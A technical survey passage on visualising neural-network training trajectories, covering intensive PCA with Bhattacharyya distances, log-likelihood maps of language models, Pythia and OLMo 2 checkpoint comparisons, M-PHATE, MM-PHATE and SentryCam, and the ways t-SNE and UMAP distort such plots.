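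Quinn, Clement and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing probabilistic models*, derived this distance with a trick from statistical physics. They imagined observing N copies of a system, divided the Hellinger distance by N, and let N approach zero. Apart from a constant factor, the divided distance is (1 − overlapᴺ)/N. For an overlap of 0.894, this is 0.067 for ten copies, 0.106 for one and 0.111 for a tenth of a copy, and the limit is −log 0.894 = 0.112. They call the limit intensive because, like temperature, it does not grow with the size of the system.

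When each snapshot is a single distribution, the choice between Hellinger and Bhattacharyya distances hardly matters. *Density estimation with LLMs* (2024) tracks how LLaMA-2's estimate of a distribution changes as its prompt gets longer. A two-dimensional embedding preserves 91% of the Hellinger distances and 90% of the Bhattacharyya distances.

The lack of an upper bound also means that a single probe item can dominate the table. The distance is infinite if one snapshot assigns zero probability to an answer to which the other assigns probability 1. Low-precision arithmetic can round small probabilities to zero, so it is safer to compute the distance from log-probabilities.

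### Intensive PCA

Quinn and colleagues called their embedding method intensive PCA. It has four steps.

1. **Measure.** Compute the Bhattacharyya distance between every pair of snapshots.
2. **Double-centre.** Apply the same formula as in classical MDS, with these distances in place of the squared distances.
3. **Decompose.** Find the eigenvalues and sort them by absolute size, because some may be negative.
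4. **Place.** Multiply each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue's absolute value to get the coordinates.

*Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) gives the same recipe for another distance, the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Negative eigenvalues appear because Bhattacharyya distances can't always be matched by distances between points in Euclidean space. This can happen with just three snapshots of a model that answers one question with two options.

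| Predicted probabilities | Axis 1 (eigenvalue 0.81) | Axis 2 (eigenvalue −0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.635 | 0.128 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −0.256 |
| (0.01, 0.99) | −0.635 | 0.128 |

The middle snapshot is 0.256 from each of the other two, which are 1.614 from each other. If these numbers were squared lengths, the three snapshots would form a triangle with sides of 0.51, 0.51 and 1.27. No such triangle exists, because the two short sides add up to less than the long one.

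Intensive PCA keeps the negative axis and subtracts its contribution, which gives the correct distance between the first two snapshots, 0.635² − 0.384² = 0.256. A reader who judges the distance by eye from the plot adds the two squares instead and gets 0.551, more than twice the true value. Two points can be far apart on the plot and still have a distance of zero if their separations on a positive and a negative axis cancel.

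This happened in the largest study of training paths to use the method, *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, by Mao, Griniasty and colleagues. In their plot of image classifiers, the second axis was negative. Some well-trained models appeared more than 4 units from the point for perfect predictions, although their actual distance from it was less than 0.2. Unlike ordinary PCA, intensive PCA can exaggerate distances, so claims about how far apart two snapshots are should come from the table of distances.

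### Explained stress

Mao and colleagues report how well a plot fits as explained stress:

1 − √(sum of squared omitted eigenvalues / sum of all squared eigenvalues).

Squaring the eigenvalues gives large ones more influence, so the share of stress explained is usually higher than the share of variance explained. The first three components of a plain random walk explain 83% of the variance and 92% of the stress.

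An embedding that fits better is not always more faithful. When Mao and colleagues applied ordinary PCA to the same predictions, three components explained 91% of the variance. But the plot separated architectures whose paths were actually close together and hid a group of unusual models that intensive PCA had revealed.

### Adding a checkpoint without refitting

A new checkpoint w needs only its distances to the m snapshots already in the embedding. Let r(w) be the mean of these distances, r(u) the mean distance from old snapshot u to all the old snapshots, and M the mean of the whole old table. Double-centring gives

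b(w, u) = −½ [d(w, u) − r(w) − r(u) + M].

The coordinate of w on axis k is the sum over all u of b(w, u) times u's entry in eigenvector k, divided by √|λₖ|. If λₖ is negative, the coordinate has its sign reversed.

A fourth snapshot with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) has coordinates (0.342, −0.137), between the points in the first two rows of the table above. The formula printed in the study by Mao and colleagues omits the sign reversal, so it would give a second coordinate of +0.137 and put the point on the wrong side of the plot. Adding an old checkpoint as if it were new reveals this error, because the new point should exactly match the checkpoint's original position.

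The old axes may not fully represent the new checkpoint's position. Its plotted distance from (0.99, 0.01) is 0.016, but the true distance is 0.025.

### Progress as a clock

If two runs pass through the same states but one learns twice as fast, comparing them step by step gives a positive distance even though their paths are identical. Mao and colleagues therefore replaced the step number with a measure of progress that runs from 0 to 1.

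They marked two reference points: "ignorance", which gives every class the same probability on every input, and "truth", which gives the correct class a probability of 1. The square roots of the class probabilities for an input form a vector of length 1, so each prediction is a point on a sphere and the shortest path between two predictions is an arc. To measure a snapshot's progress, they found the point on the shortest path from ignorance to truth that is closest to the snapshot, using the average angle over all inputs as the distance. Progress is how far along the path that point lies, as a fraction of the whole path.

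With one input and two classes, ignorance and truth are 45° apart. The prediction (0.9, 0.1) is 18.4° from the truth, so its progress is 1 − 18.4/45 = 0.59.

To compare two runs, Mao and colleagues interpolated between checkpoints to get predictions at equal levels of progress, then averaged the Bhattacharyya distances between the two runs' predictions. Compared this way, a wide residual network (an image classifier with shortcut connections between layers) and a smaller version followed nearly the same path, though the larger one was further along after the same number of updates.

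Across all the models, progress had an R² of 0.95 with training error and 0.88 with test error, but it is not the same as accuracy. A ten-class model that is completely certain of every answer can be wrong on two thirds of the inputs and still have a progress of 1. Computing progress also requires a correct answer for every input. If progress falls and then recovers during a run, several checkpoints have the same progress, so averaging over progress can hide a return to an earlier state. Any search for recurring regimes should therefore keep the checkpoints in their original order.

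### The shared path of 2,296 configurations

Mao and colleagues trained six kinds of network on CIFAR-10, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a vision transformer. They varied the optimiser, batch size, weight decay, data augmentation and random initialisation, for a total of 2,296 configurations. With about 70 checkpoints each, they had 151,407 models, and they computed one joint embedding from every model's predictions on the 50,000 training images.

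Three dimensions explained 76% of the stress, and 50 explained 98%. In a smaller ImageNet study of 792 models from three architectures, three dimensions explained 84%. On CIFAR-10 test images they explained 63%, and the architectures' paths were more distinct.

The researchers also grouped the runs by the distances between their whole paths, and the groups mostly matched the architectures. The optimiser and batch size had the next largest effect on the grouping, and weight decay had little. Runs that differed only in their random start stayed very close together, with a median distance of about 0.05 from their average at the same level of progress.

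These results come only from runs that trained successfully. The researchers started 3,120 configurations and excluded 824 that failed, mostly vision transformers and large residual networks. The failed runs are the most likely to have left the common path, so the results show that successful runs resemble one another but are weaker evidence about training in general.

Axes computed from only 50 of the 50,000 training images still preserved most of the distances measured on the full set. Small samples of test images worked less well and gave more diffuse paths. For ImageNet, compressing the 1,000 class probabilities with a random matrix also gave a similar embedding. However, all of these images came from a single task.

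### Models that left the path

Some models lay far from the common path. Mao and colleagues studied those with a distance of more than 2 from the truth. This distance is half the usual cross-entropy loss, so it is ½ log 10 = 1.15 for a model that gives ten classes equal probability. The models they studied therefore did worse than uniform guessing, because they assigned high probability to wrong classes.

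About 1,500 of the stray points had an error of 90%, the same as random guessing, so an accuracy curve would not distinguish them from untrained models. They came from 370 runs, with more than 85% coming from 145 of those runs. Over half of the networks involved later trained to zero error, so leaving the path did not mean a run had failed.

The causes seem to differ by stage. Early in training, most stray models had been trained with large-batch stochastic gradient descent, with or without momentum. Later in training, most had been trained with Adam, the optimiser that AdamW modifies. One convolutional architecture, AllCNN, had no stray models.

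The ImageNet runs had another kind of outlier, caused by software. The distance between an untrained ResNet-50 and ignorance was almost as large as the distance between ignorance and the truth. The network's normalisation layers started with default values for the mean and spread of their inputs, which made the activations very large. This effect disappears within five to ten updates. The researchers left the first ImageNet checkpoint out of their plots, but passing a few batches through the network before recording that checkpoint also fixes the problem.

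### What shared start and end points explain

Nearly all of these runs start near uniform predictions and move toward the correct labels, so their joint embedding must have one long shared axis. A null model of 2,296 unrelated random walks would be too weak a comparison, because three dimensions would explain less than 0.1% of its stress.

Mao and colleagues built another embedding from just four points: ignorance, truth, and the average models at about 20% and 80% progress. They removed the stray models and placed the rest on its three axes, which preserved pairwise distances about as well as the first eight dimensions of the original embedding. The four points therefore account for most of the structure. The researchers suggest that networks of all kinds learn the same easy images first and the same hard ones last.

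However, the end points do not determine the route. During the middle of training, all the runs stayed well away from the shortest path between ignorance and truth, and they did so in similar ways, which is more informative than the low dimension.

To test whether networks need a common starting point to follow a common path, the researchers first trained AllCNN networks on random labels, then retrained them on the correct ones. The shortest paths from these new starting points to the truth pass no closer than about 0.8 to ignorance, but the networks came within 0.1 to 0.5 of it. Most had joined the usual path by a progress of about 0.27, typically within three epochs. A common starting point is therefore not necessary, at least for this configuration.

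Training on random labels also gave low-dimensional paths, although those labels contain no pattern to learn. In a separate experiment with artificial data and scattered starting points, the researchers compared 200 models from the same moment early in training. Those models did not lie in a few dimensions, even though the complete training paths did. The low dimensionality therefore comes much more from movement over time than from similarity between models at any one moment.

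*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) found that linear classifiers trace a surface similar to that of deep networks on CIFAR-10. In linear regression, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error on pattern i in the data by 1 − αλᵢ, where α is the learning rate and λᵢ is the strength of the pattern. With α = 0.5, the error on a pattern of strength 1 halves at each step, while the error on one of strength 0.1 shrinks by only 5%. The path therefore follows the strong pattern first and then bends towards the weak one, even though the learning rule stays the same.

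In the same analysis, three conditions keep the dimension low: a few patterns dominate the data, the initial weights are small compared with the correct ones, and training is short. Small initial weights make all models start with nearly the same predictions, so a shared start does help keep the dimension low. These linear models can't develop new internal mechanisms, so neither a low dimension nor a bend is good evidence that a deep network has developed them.

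### Maps of language models from log-likelihoods

A language model assigns a probability to tens of thousands of tokens at every position, so a full table of its next-token probabilities is very large. In *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025) record only one number per text, the log-probability that the model gives to the whole text. This number is the sum of the log-probabilities of the text's tokens, so its unit stays the same however many tokens a tokenizer splits the text into.

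They double-centre the table by subtracting each model's mean and then each text's mean. If the rows of the centred table are q₁, q₂ and so on, and N is the number of texts,

‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² / N ≈ 2 KL(pᵢ, pⱼ).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log pᵢ(x) − log pⱼ(x) over texts x generated by model i. It measures how much worse model j predicts those texts than model i does.

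When r = log pⱼ(x) − log pᵢ(x) is small, the divergence is about half the variance of r over texts from model i. The probabilities of model j add up to 1, so the average of eʳ over these texts is exactly 1. For small r, eʳ is close to 1 + r + r²/2, so the average of r is about minus half the average of r². The divergence is minus the average of r, so it is about half the average of r². This is close to half the variance because the square of the average of r is negligible.

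For (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4), the exact divergence is 0.0204 and half the variance is 0.0205. For (0.5, 0.5) and (0.99, 0.01), the values are 1.61 and 2.64, so the approximation is poor when models differ a lot. It also assumes that both models are close to the source of the probe texts.

Oyama and colleagues mapped 1,018 models using 10,000 short texts from the Pile. Scoring a 7-billion-parameter model took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. The exact divergence is too hard to compute for whole texts, so they compared their squared distances with another approximation, computed from the same models' token probabilities. The correlation was 0.90 in a test on pairs of models that share a tokenizer.

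Double-centring removes each checkpoint's average loss from the map of a training path. If a checkpoint improves by the same amount on every text, its row of the centred table does not change. A researcher who wants the map to include average loss can skip the step that subtracts each model's mean.

Later work changes what the columns contain. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) averages the log-likelihoods within each domain of text and uses the averages to choose training data. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) records the log-probability of a fixed response to a given prompt, so the comparison also covers how models answer questions.

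### Successive checkpoints on the map

In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino and colleagues placed Pythia checkpoints on such a map and measured typical divergences in bits per byte of text. For comparison, they estimate that the texts contain about 0.71 bits of information per byte.

| Comparison | Median divergence |
|---|---|
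| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, last 50,000 steps | 0.011 |
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, first 50,000 steps after warm-up | 0.067 |
| Final checkpoints of different seeds, 410 million parameters | 0.12 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after rounding weights to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Final checkpoints of different sizes | 0.48 |

The rows on fine-tuning and rounding come from other language models, but they suggest that every checkpoint in a trajectory should run at the same numerical precision, because rounding the weights can change the predictions far more than 1,000 steps of training.

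During warm-up (the first 1,430 steps), most divergences between neighbouring checkpoints exceeded 10 bits per byte. The approximation requires models that are close together, so these values show that the model changed a great deal but don't reliably measure how much.

Late in training, the predictions seem to settle while the weights keep moving. Kishino and colleagues modeled the squared distance from a starting checkpoint as a power of the elapsed time. The exponent was about 1 for the weights, as in a random walk, and about 0.2 for the log-likelihoods. When the interval grows from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, the squared distance therefore increases about tenfold for the weights but only about 1.6-fold for the log-likelihoods.

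The researchers suggest that many different weights produce the same predictions, partly because hidden units are interchangeable. However, the units usually don't swap places within a single run. A simpler explanation is jitter, or random variation between checkpoints. If jitter made up about 93% of the squared distance at 1,000 steps, and the rest grew in proportion to time, the total would also increase about 1.6-fold. The angles between successive movements would help decide between the two explanations.

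The choice of texts may also make the predictions look more stable than they are. Kishino and colleagues removed the 300 texts whose log-likelihood changed most between neighbouring checkpoints after warm-up. The text that changed most was a meaningless string of repeated symbols, but this rule would also remove a text that a model suddenly learned to predict.

Their main plots use t-SNE, a method that keeps close neighbours together but does not preserve large distances. Some training paths appear to jump in two dimensions but not in three. In three dimensions, the late training path of the 2.8-billion-parameter model looks like a spiral, which could suggest a recurring regime. But the spiral's period grew when the researchers increased t-SNE's perplexity, the setting that controls how many neighbours it considers. They therefore attribute the spiral mainly to the plotting method.

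## Embedding internal activations over training

A model's activations can change while its outputs stay the same. Hoogland and colleagues found that this happened before induction heads formed. Embedding activations can reveal changes that embedding predictions would miss, but activations vary by epoch, hidden unit and probe input, so a researcher has to decide what each point in the plot represents.

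### Units as points or inputs as points

| | Unit map | Input map |
|---|---|---|
| One point | One hidden unit at one epoch | One probe input at one epoch |
| Its numbers | The unit's activation on every probe input | Every unit's activation on that input |
| Two points are close when | Two units respond to the same inputs | The network represents two inputs alike |

In a unit map, each point is a unit, described by its activations on a set of inputs. The map shows how units differ in what they respond to, and it can include units from different layers and seeds because they are all measured on the same inputs. In an input map, each point is an input, described by the activations it produces across units, so the map shows which inputs the network has learned to distinguish. This works within a single run, but runs with different seeds must be aligned first because their units don't correspond.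 Both maps show a checkpoint as a cloud of points, and each point traces a path over training.

### Multislice PHATE

*Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2019) introduced Multislice PHATE (M-PHATE), a six-step method for making a unit map.

1. **Standardise.** For each unit at each epoch, subtract its mean activation over the probe inputs and divide by the standard deviation. A unit whose responses all double therefore stays where it is.
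2. **Link units within an epoch.** Units i and j get the similarity exp(−(distance/σ)^α), where σ is the distance from unit i to its kth nearest unit.
3. **Link each unit to itself at other epochs.** The similarity is exp(−(distance/ε)²), where ε is the average distance from a unit to its own κth nearest epoch.
4. **Set all other similarities to zero.** Two different units at two different epochs get no link.
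5. **Diffuse.** Average the table with its transpose to make it symmetric, then divide each row by its sum. The entries are now the probabilities of a random walk between points. Raising the table to the power t gives the probabilities after t steps.
6. **Place.** Take the logarithm of every entry, measure the straight-line distances between rows and apply MDS.

The last two steps make up PHATE, a method biologists already used. It places two points close together if random walks starting from them tend to end in the same places.

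Gigante and colleagues tested M-PHATE on a digit classifier with 192 hidden units, trained for 300 epochs. They counted how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the activations were also among its ten nearest in the plot. They did this separately for two kinds of neighbour: other units at the same epoch, and the same unit at other epochs. Random placement would preserve, on average, 5% of neighbours in the first case (10/191) and 3% in the second (10/299).

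| Method | Neighbouring units kept | Neighbouring epochs kept |
|---|---|---|
| PHATE without special links | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| PHATE with the links (M-PHATE) | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| t-SNE without special links | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| t-SNE with the links | 0.13 | 0.91 |

Without the links, both methods preserved almost none of the similarities between units. M-PHATE did five times better than chance but still misplaced about three quarters of the neighbours, so a small group of units in the plot needs checking against the activations.

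Gigante and colleagues also trained networks on five tasks in turn, to study how learning a new task makes a network forget earlier ones. They grouped the units in the plot before and after each task switch and measured how well the two groupings agreed. Across nine combinations of training method and task type, agreement correlated at −0.94 with the final validation loss. This correlation comes mostly from the three combinations with the hardest task type, which had both the highest losses and the lowest agreement. Across the other six, the published averages give a correlation of only about −0.1.

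### What the links draw by themselves

The links between epochs can produce a smooth path from a unit that learns nothing. Suppose a unit's activations take a random step of equal length at each epoch, all at right angles. The squared distance between two epochs is then proportional to the time between them. With κ = 5, the unit's fifth-nearest epoch is usually three epochs away, so the similarity at a lag of L epochs is about exp(−L/3). This is 0.72 for neighbouring epochs, 0.04 for epochs ten apart and 0.00005 for epochs thirty apart. The diffusion therefore moves along the unit's history one short stretch at a time, and the plot shows a continuous thread in order of time. (Standardising limits how far a unit can wander, but this hardly matters over short lags.)

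The links impose structure even on pure noise, which has no order in time. If every epoch's activations are fresh random numbers, all distances are nearly equal and every permitted link has a strength of about e⁻¹ = 0.37. A unit is linked to itself at every epoch but not to other units at other epochs, so the method pulls each unit's points together, although they are no more alike than any other points.

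The missing links can also separate identical points. Suppose units A and B swap activations between two epochs, so that A's activations at epoch 1 are the same as B's at epoch 2. With k = κ = 1, the four points form a square whose sides are links of strength 0.37, and the identical points are at opposite corners with no link between them. After two diffusion steps, identical points are 2.19 apart, while points joined by a side, which have different activations, are 1.61 apart.

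A researcher can see how much of a plot comes from the links by shuffling the unit labels independently at every epoch and refitting. The shuffled threads no longer follow real units, so any remaining grouping by label is an effect of the method. The neighbour scores in the table above cannot detect this effect because they don't include comparisons between different units at different epochs.

### MM-PHATE and recurrent networks

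A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and updates its hidden units at each step. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (Xie, Voinov and colleagues, 2026) adapts M-PHATE to such networks. In the adapted method, MM-PHATE, each point represents one unit at one time step in one epoch, and is linked to the points for the same unit at all other time steps and epochs.

The first test of MM-PHATE used artificial data with a known change. In a Hopf bifurcation, a system settles to a fixed point while a control parameter μ is below zero and circles at radius √μ once μ is above zero. Six simulated units followed a system whose μ rose from −1 to 2 over the epochs, and four control units followed one whose μ stayed at −1. MM-PHATE placed the later epochs of the six units on one shared orbit and kept the control units apart. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP mostly drew loops that widened as the oscillation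 grew.

Standardising the data may explain part of this advantage. MM-PHATE removes the size of each unit's response at every time step, while Xie and colleagues centred the data for the other methods but did not rescale it. Running PCA on standardised data would show how much the links add.

MM-PHATE also showed the six changing units as separate threads, which Xie and colleagues count as a strength. However, they had generated these units by copying one signal and adding small variations. PCA and t-SNE placed the copies on top of each other, which is arguably more accurate. MM-PHATE's links alone would tend to separate them.

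In another control, two groups had identical underlying dynamics, but Xie and colleagues smoothly distorted the coordinates of one. MM-PHATE kept the circular shape of both groups but still separated them, so separation in an MM-PHATE plot does not prove that groups have different dynamics.

The main example with real data is a 20-unit network that learned to classify the direction of a monkey's reach from brain recordings, with 74% validation accuracy. Xie and colleagues measured how widely the units spread out in the embedding at each time step, which they call intra-step entropy. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the direction from the hidden units at one time step.

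| Epochs | Spread of units in the embedding | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | Roughly steady | Changes little |
| 30–50 | Falls early in the sequence, rises late | Late steps start to pull ahead |
| 50–90 | Rises at most steps | Early steps peak around epochs 50–60 |
| 90–200 | Rises early in the sequence, falls late | Early steps overfit, late steps hold a plateau |

The probes use the hidden units directly, so their agreement with the phases is good evidence that the embedding reflects something real. The evidence is not fully independent, because Xie and colleagues chose the boundary between early and late steps (step 350 of 600) based on the spread in the embedding. A separate estimate of how much information the hidden units carry about the direction was also higher for late steps.

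In an ablation, Xie and colleagues blanked out the inputs either before or after step 350 and tested the trained network on the rest. After about epoch 80, its accuracy was similar with either part alone and much higher with the full sequence. The network therefore needed both parts, but the ablation doesn't show that it relied more on the later one.

The phases differed on a second task. In a 30-unit network that recognised human activities from smartphone sensors, the late-step spread levelled off and then fell as validation accuracy improved, whereas in the reaching network the late fall came after validation accuracy had stopped improving. A fall in spread therefore can't be interpreted without a measure of performance.

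MM-PHATE assumes that activations change gradually, and Xie and colleagues warn that abrupt restarts or extreme learning rates may make its plots harder to interpret. It is also computationally demanding, so they embedded only about 130,000 of the reaching network's 2.4 million combinations of unit, time step and epoch. They kept all of the first 29 epochs but only every fifth one after that, so early training has more weight in the plot.

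### What t-SNE and UMAP preserve and distort

UMAP, like t-SNE, mainly tries to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it. It gives a neighbour at distance d the similarity

exp(−(d − ρ)/σ),

where ρ is the distance to the point's nearest neighbour and σ adjusts to how crowded its surroundings are. It then moves the plotted points until their similarities match these as closely as possible. t-SNE has no ρ but also adjusts the scale around each point.

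Because the scale is local, the size of a cluster in the plot doesn't reliably reflect its size in the original space. If one point has neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, and another has neighbours at 10, 20 and 30, both ρ and σ are ten times larger for the second point. The two sets of similarities are therefore identical, and nothing in them makes UMAP draw the second group larger. Likewise, if a model moves a tenth as far between late checkpoints as between early ones, the plot can still show it moving at a steady pace.

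Points outside the neighbourhood have a similarity of nearly zero, whether they are twice as far away or two hundred times as far. Gaps are therefore unreliable, because their size depends largely on how the algorithm pushes unrelated points apart.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that a t-SNE plot does not always reveal how strongly the data cluster. In one example, the plot shows two clear clusters although all pairwise distances in the data are almost equal. This matters for activations because independent noise in many dimensions also has nearly equal distances. Conversely, adding a single badly placed point to two real clusters can turn the plot into a shapeless blob. The paper also proves that t-SNE can't draw one point far from all the others, whatever the data, so a severely anomalous checkpoint may look ordinary.

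The points' starting positions largely determine the overall layout. UMAP normally starts from a spectral layout computed from the eigenvectors of the neighbour graph, while t-SNE has traditionally started from random positions. *Statistical embedding* (2021) reviews experiments by Kobak and Linderman in which UMAP preserved global structure as badly as t-SNE when both started at random, and t-SNE started from PCA did as well as UMAP. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) explains this theoretically. The optimisation makes small local adjustments, so it largely keeps the starting arrangement and can't create global structure that the starting positions lack.

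*ActUp* (2023) found that neither method could unroll a rolled-up sheet of points without spectral initialization. In *Generalizable Spectral Embedding with an Application to UMAP* (2025), UMAP preserved the global structure of curved test data when initialized spectrally but lost it when initialized with PCA.

If each snapshot in a training run is linked mainly to its neighbours in time, the eigenvectors of the neighbour graph are approximately cosine waves, as in the PCA of a random walk. UMAP initialized with these eigenvectors therefore starts with an arch and may keep it. Similar arches in PCA and UMAP are thus not independent evidence of a turning point.

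UMAP can distort a long, thin set of points if it starts from a poor initialisation. *Selecting the independent coordinates of manifolds with large aspect ratios* (2019) applied UMAP to points from a single long stripe, which is roughly the shape of a training path. A standard spectral initialisation produced knots, and some plots broke the stripe into separate pieces. In a plot of training, a reader could mistake a knot for a recurring regime and a break for a sudden transition. Running the optimisation for longer can remove these faults.

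The neighbourhood size, which t-SNE sets through its perplexity, also changes the plot. Small values break the data into local pieces. According to *Towards a comprehensive visualization of structure in data* (2021), t-SNE also captures global structure if the perplexity is large enough. No single value is correct, so a feature that appears at only one setting is weak evidence. The spiral in the Pythia paths of the previous section is also weak evidence, because its period grew with the perplexity.

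### Refitting and checking neighbourhoods

1. **List the neighbours.** Find each point's k nearest neighbours in the original activations.
2. **Refit.** Use at least three neighbourhood sizes, such as 10, 30 and 100, and start each from PCA, from a spectral layout and from several random layouts.
3. **Score each fit.** Compute the share of neighbours it keeps, separately within epochs and between epochs. With N points in the comparison, random placement keeps k/(N − 1).
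4. **Score the feature by itself.** Repeat the calculation for only the points around the gap, bend or loop of interest, because a good average can hide a local failure.
5. **Measure the feature in the original space.** For a gap, compare the distance between the two groups with the usual distance between neighbours inside each group.
6. **Refit a null model.** Put a random walk with the run's own step lengths through the same settings.

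When there are few points, random placement can preserve many of each point's nearest neighbours. In the 20-unit reaching network, MM-PHATE kept 85% of each unit's 15 nearest neighbours and UMAP kept 81%, but random placement would keep 79%. MM-PHATE's advantage was much clearer with five neighbours, where it kept 62% and UMAP kept 29%, against 26% by chance.

Refits must agree before a layout can be trusted, but agreement alone isn't enough. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) found that UMAP and a similar method, TriMap, gave consistently poor results from random starts. Ten random starts can therefore agree on a wrong layout, so the list includes other kinds of start and a check in the original space.

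### Live monitoring with SentryCam

Watching a run as it happens requires adding new points to the plot before training ends. A learned projection can do this because it is a small network that maps any activation vector to two coordinates, including vectors it wasn't trained on.

Yang and Dong (2024) built an input map of this kind, called SentryCam, in *Neural Surveillance*. At each new epoch, SentryCam trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses activations to two numbers and then reconstructs them. The training objective combines the UMAP objective with the reconstruction error. The training data are the current activations and those from 2, 4, 8, 16 or more epochs earlier, with the gap doubling each time. At epoch 100, the earlier activations come from epochs 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36, which takes far less computation than using all 99 earlier epochs.

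The probe inputs and the layer have to stay the same throughout. The axes should too, but SentryCam makes a new projection at every epoch, and its links to earlier epochs help keep the axes consistent but don't guarantee it. One safeguard is to keep a few hundred activation vectors from early epochs, pass them through each new projection and measure how far their projected positions move. If they move as much as those of the current activations, the apparent motion comes from the projection.

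The average size and spread of activations shift during training, which can make the autoencoder unstable. Yang and Dong therefore normalise each input's values separately and compare epochs by the angle between activation vectors. This makes the plot steadier but hides much of any real growth in the activations, so a monitor should record the vectors' average length as a separate curve.

SentryCam was fast enough to keep up with the larger models in the tests. But for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, each plot took about six times as long as a training epoch, so one processor could keep up only by plotting every sixth epoch, and plotting every epoch would require several. Of two earlier methods, DVI took almost twice as long per plot and had to process the epochs in order, while TimeVis could start only after training had ended.

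On one model, DVI scored better than SentryCam at preserving the order of distances between epochs, but its plot squeezed all the inputs into a single elongated cluster. SentryCam also has a weakness, since the UMAP objective does not explicitly preserve large distances. *Parametric UMAP embeddings for representation and semi-supervised learning* (2020) addresses this by adding a term that rewards preserving global structure.

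Yang and Dong also used SentryCam to look for forgetting in networks that learned groups of handwritten digits one after another. When they trained a network with a method that replays old examples, the first group's clusters lost the most detail in the plot. But the network still classified 94.3% of that group correctly at the end, compared with 82.8% of the third. Blurred clusters are therefore a reason to check accuracy, since they are not enough to show forgetting.

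### Comparing OLMo 2 checkpoints without a plot

Researchers can also compare checkpoints as whole clouds of activations, without projecting them or needing shared axes. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (Ashoff and Rodu, 2026) did this for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, an open model with 16 layers and 2,048 activations per token in each layer. It used 30 of the model's 267 public checkpoints, half from the main stage of training and half from a shorter second stage, in which the developers trained three versions of the model and averaged them.

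Ashoff and Rodu used a probe set of 358 example sentences from WordNet, a dictionary database, each containing a chosen word such as "break" or "run". For every checkpoint, they recorded the activations at that word, and they compared the resulting clouds of activations.

1. Draw random subsamples from each cloud.
2. Grow a ball around every point, and record the sizes at which separate groups merge and loops open or close.
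3. Turn each record into a curve. The curve does not depend on the direction of the axes or on the overall scale.
4. Measure the difference between the two checkpoints' sets of curves.
5. Mix the curves, split them at random B times and count how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (1 + that count)/(B + 1).

During the main stage, the checkpoints tended to move away from the untrained model, but irregularly. If the 15 checkpoints were evenly spaced over the roughly 4 trillion training tokens, they would be nearly 300 billion tokens apart, too far to show a short-lived change.

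In the second stage, the structure varied while the learning rate was high and settled as the rate fell to zero. The falling learning rate alone would stabilize the activations, because the weights barely move when the rate is near zero. A control run at a constant learning rate could show whether anything else contributed.

The p-values also need careful interpretation because every subsample comes from the same 358 sentences. Drawing more subsamples makes smaller differences significant without adding evidence about the model. With enough subsamples, any two checkpoints with different weights will probably differ significantly. It would be more informative to compare the size of the difference between checkpoints with the difference between two seeds or between two halves of the sentences.

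Ashoff and Rodu also compared the layers of the finished model with its last layer. The structure changed sharply in the early layers and smoothly in the later ones. Trajectories recorded at different layers can therefore look different, and a turning point that appears in several neighbouring layers is less likely to result from the choice of layer.

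## Marking stable, recurring and anomalous regimes

A regime needs a rule for where it begins and ends, so that anyone with the same table of snapshots would mark the same stretch. The rule for a stable regime relies on repeated measurements, the rule for a recurring regime on comparison with earlier snapshots from the same run, and the rule for an anomalous regime on comparison with runs that used other seeds.

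### Stability against repeat measurements

1. Measure several snapshots twice and take ε as the 95th percentile of the distances between repeats. For losses, use pairs of checkpoints saved a few steps apart instead.
2. Compare every distance between successive snapshots with ε.
3. Allow for the number of comparisons. Pythia's 154 checkpoints give 153 successive pairs, and about eight of them would exceed the 95th percentile even if nothing changed. A single excess is therefore weak evidence that a stable stretch has ended.
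4. Plot the average squared distance between snapshots k intervals apart against k.

The last step detects slow drift. Noise adds the same amount to the average squared distance at every k, a random walk adds an amount proportional to k, and steady movement adds an amount proportional to k². Suppose noise contributes 1 and the model moves 0.1 per interval in a fixed direction. The average is then 1.01 for neighbouring snapshots, which looks like pure noise, but 5 for snapshots 20 intervals apart. A random walk with steps of the same length would give 1.01 and 1.2.

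A model can also settle simply because its learning rate has fallen. Van der Wal and colleagues trained linear probes to extract seven kinds of linguistic information from Pythia's activations, then measured the angle between probes from successive checkpoints. The angle peaked around step 2,000, at the end of warm-up, and fell to about 20° by the end of training, roughly following the learning rate. Measuring the angle between two probes trained on the same checkpoint would show how much of the remaining 20° is noise.

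### Lasting changes and single odd checkpoints

A large distance between two neighbouring checkpoints may mark a lasting change or one odd checkpoint. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing several checkpoints on each side of a possible boundary. They average the model's output probabilities over the L checkpoints before the boundary to get p, and over the L checkpoints after it to get q. Their preferred measure of the difference works out as

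D = ½ × the sum over possible outputs of (p − q)² / (p + q).

D is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they share no output. For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.19. A boundary is a local maximum of D. If the probabilities change at a steady pace, D stays roughly level and has no peak, so this method is less likely than clustering to split a smooth change into pieces.

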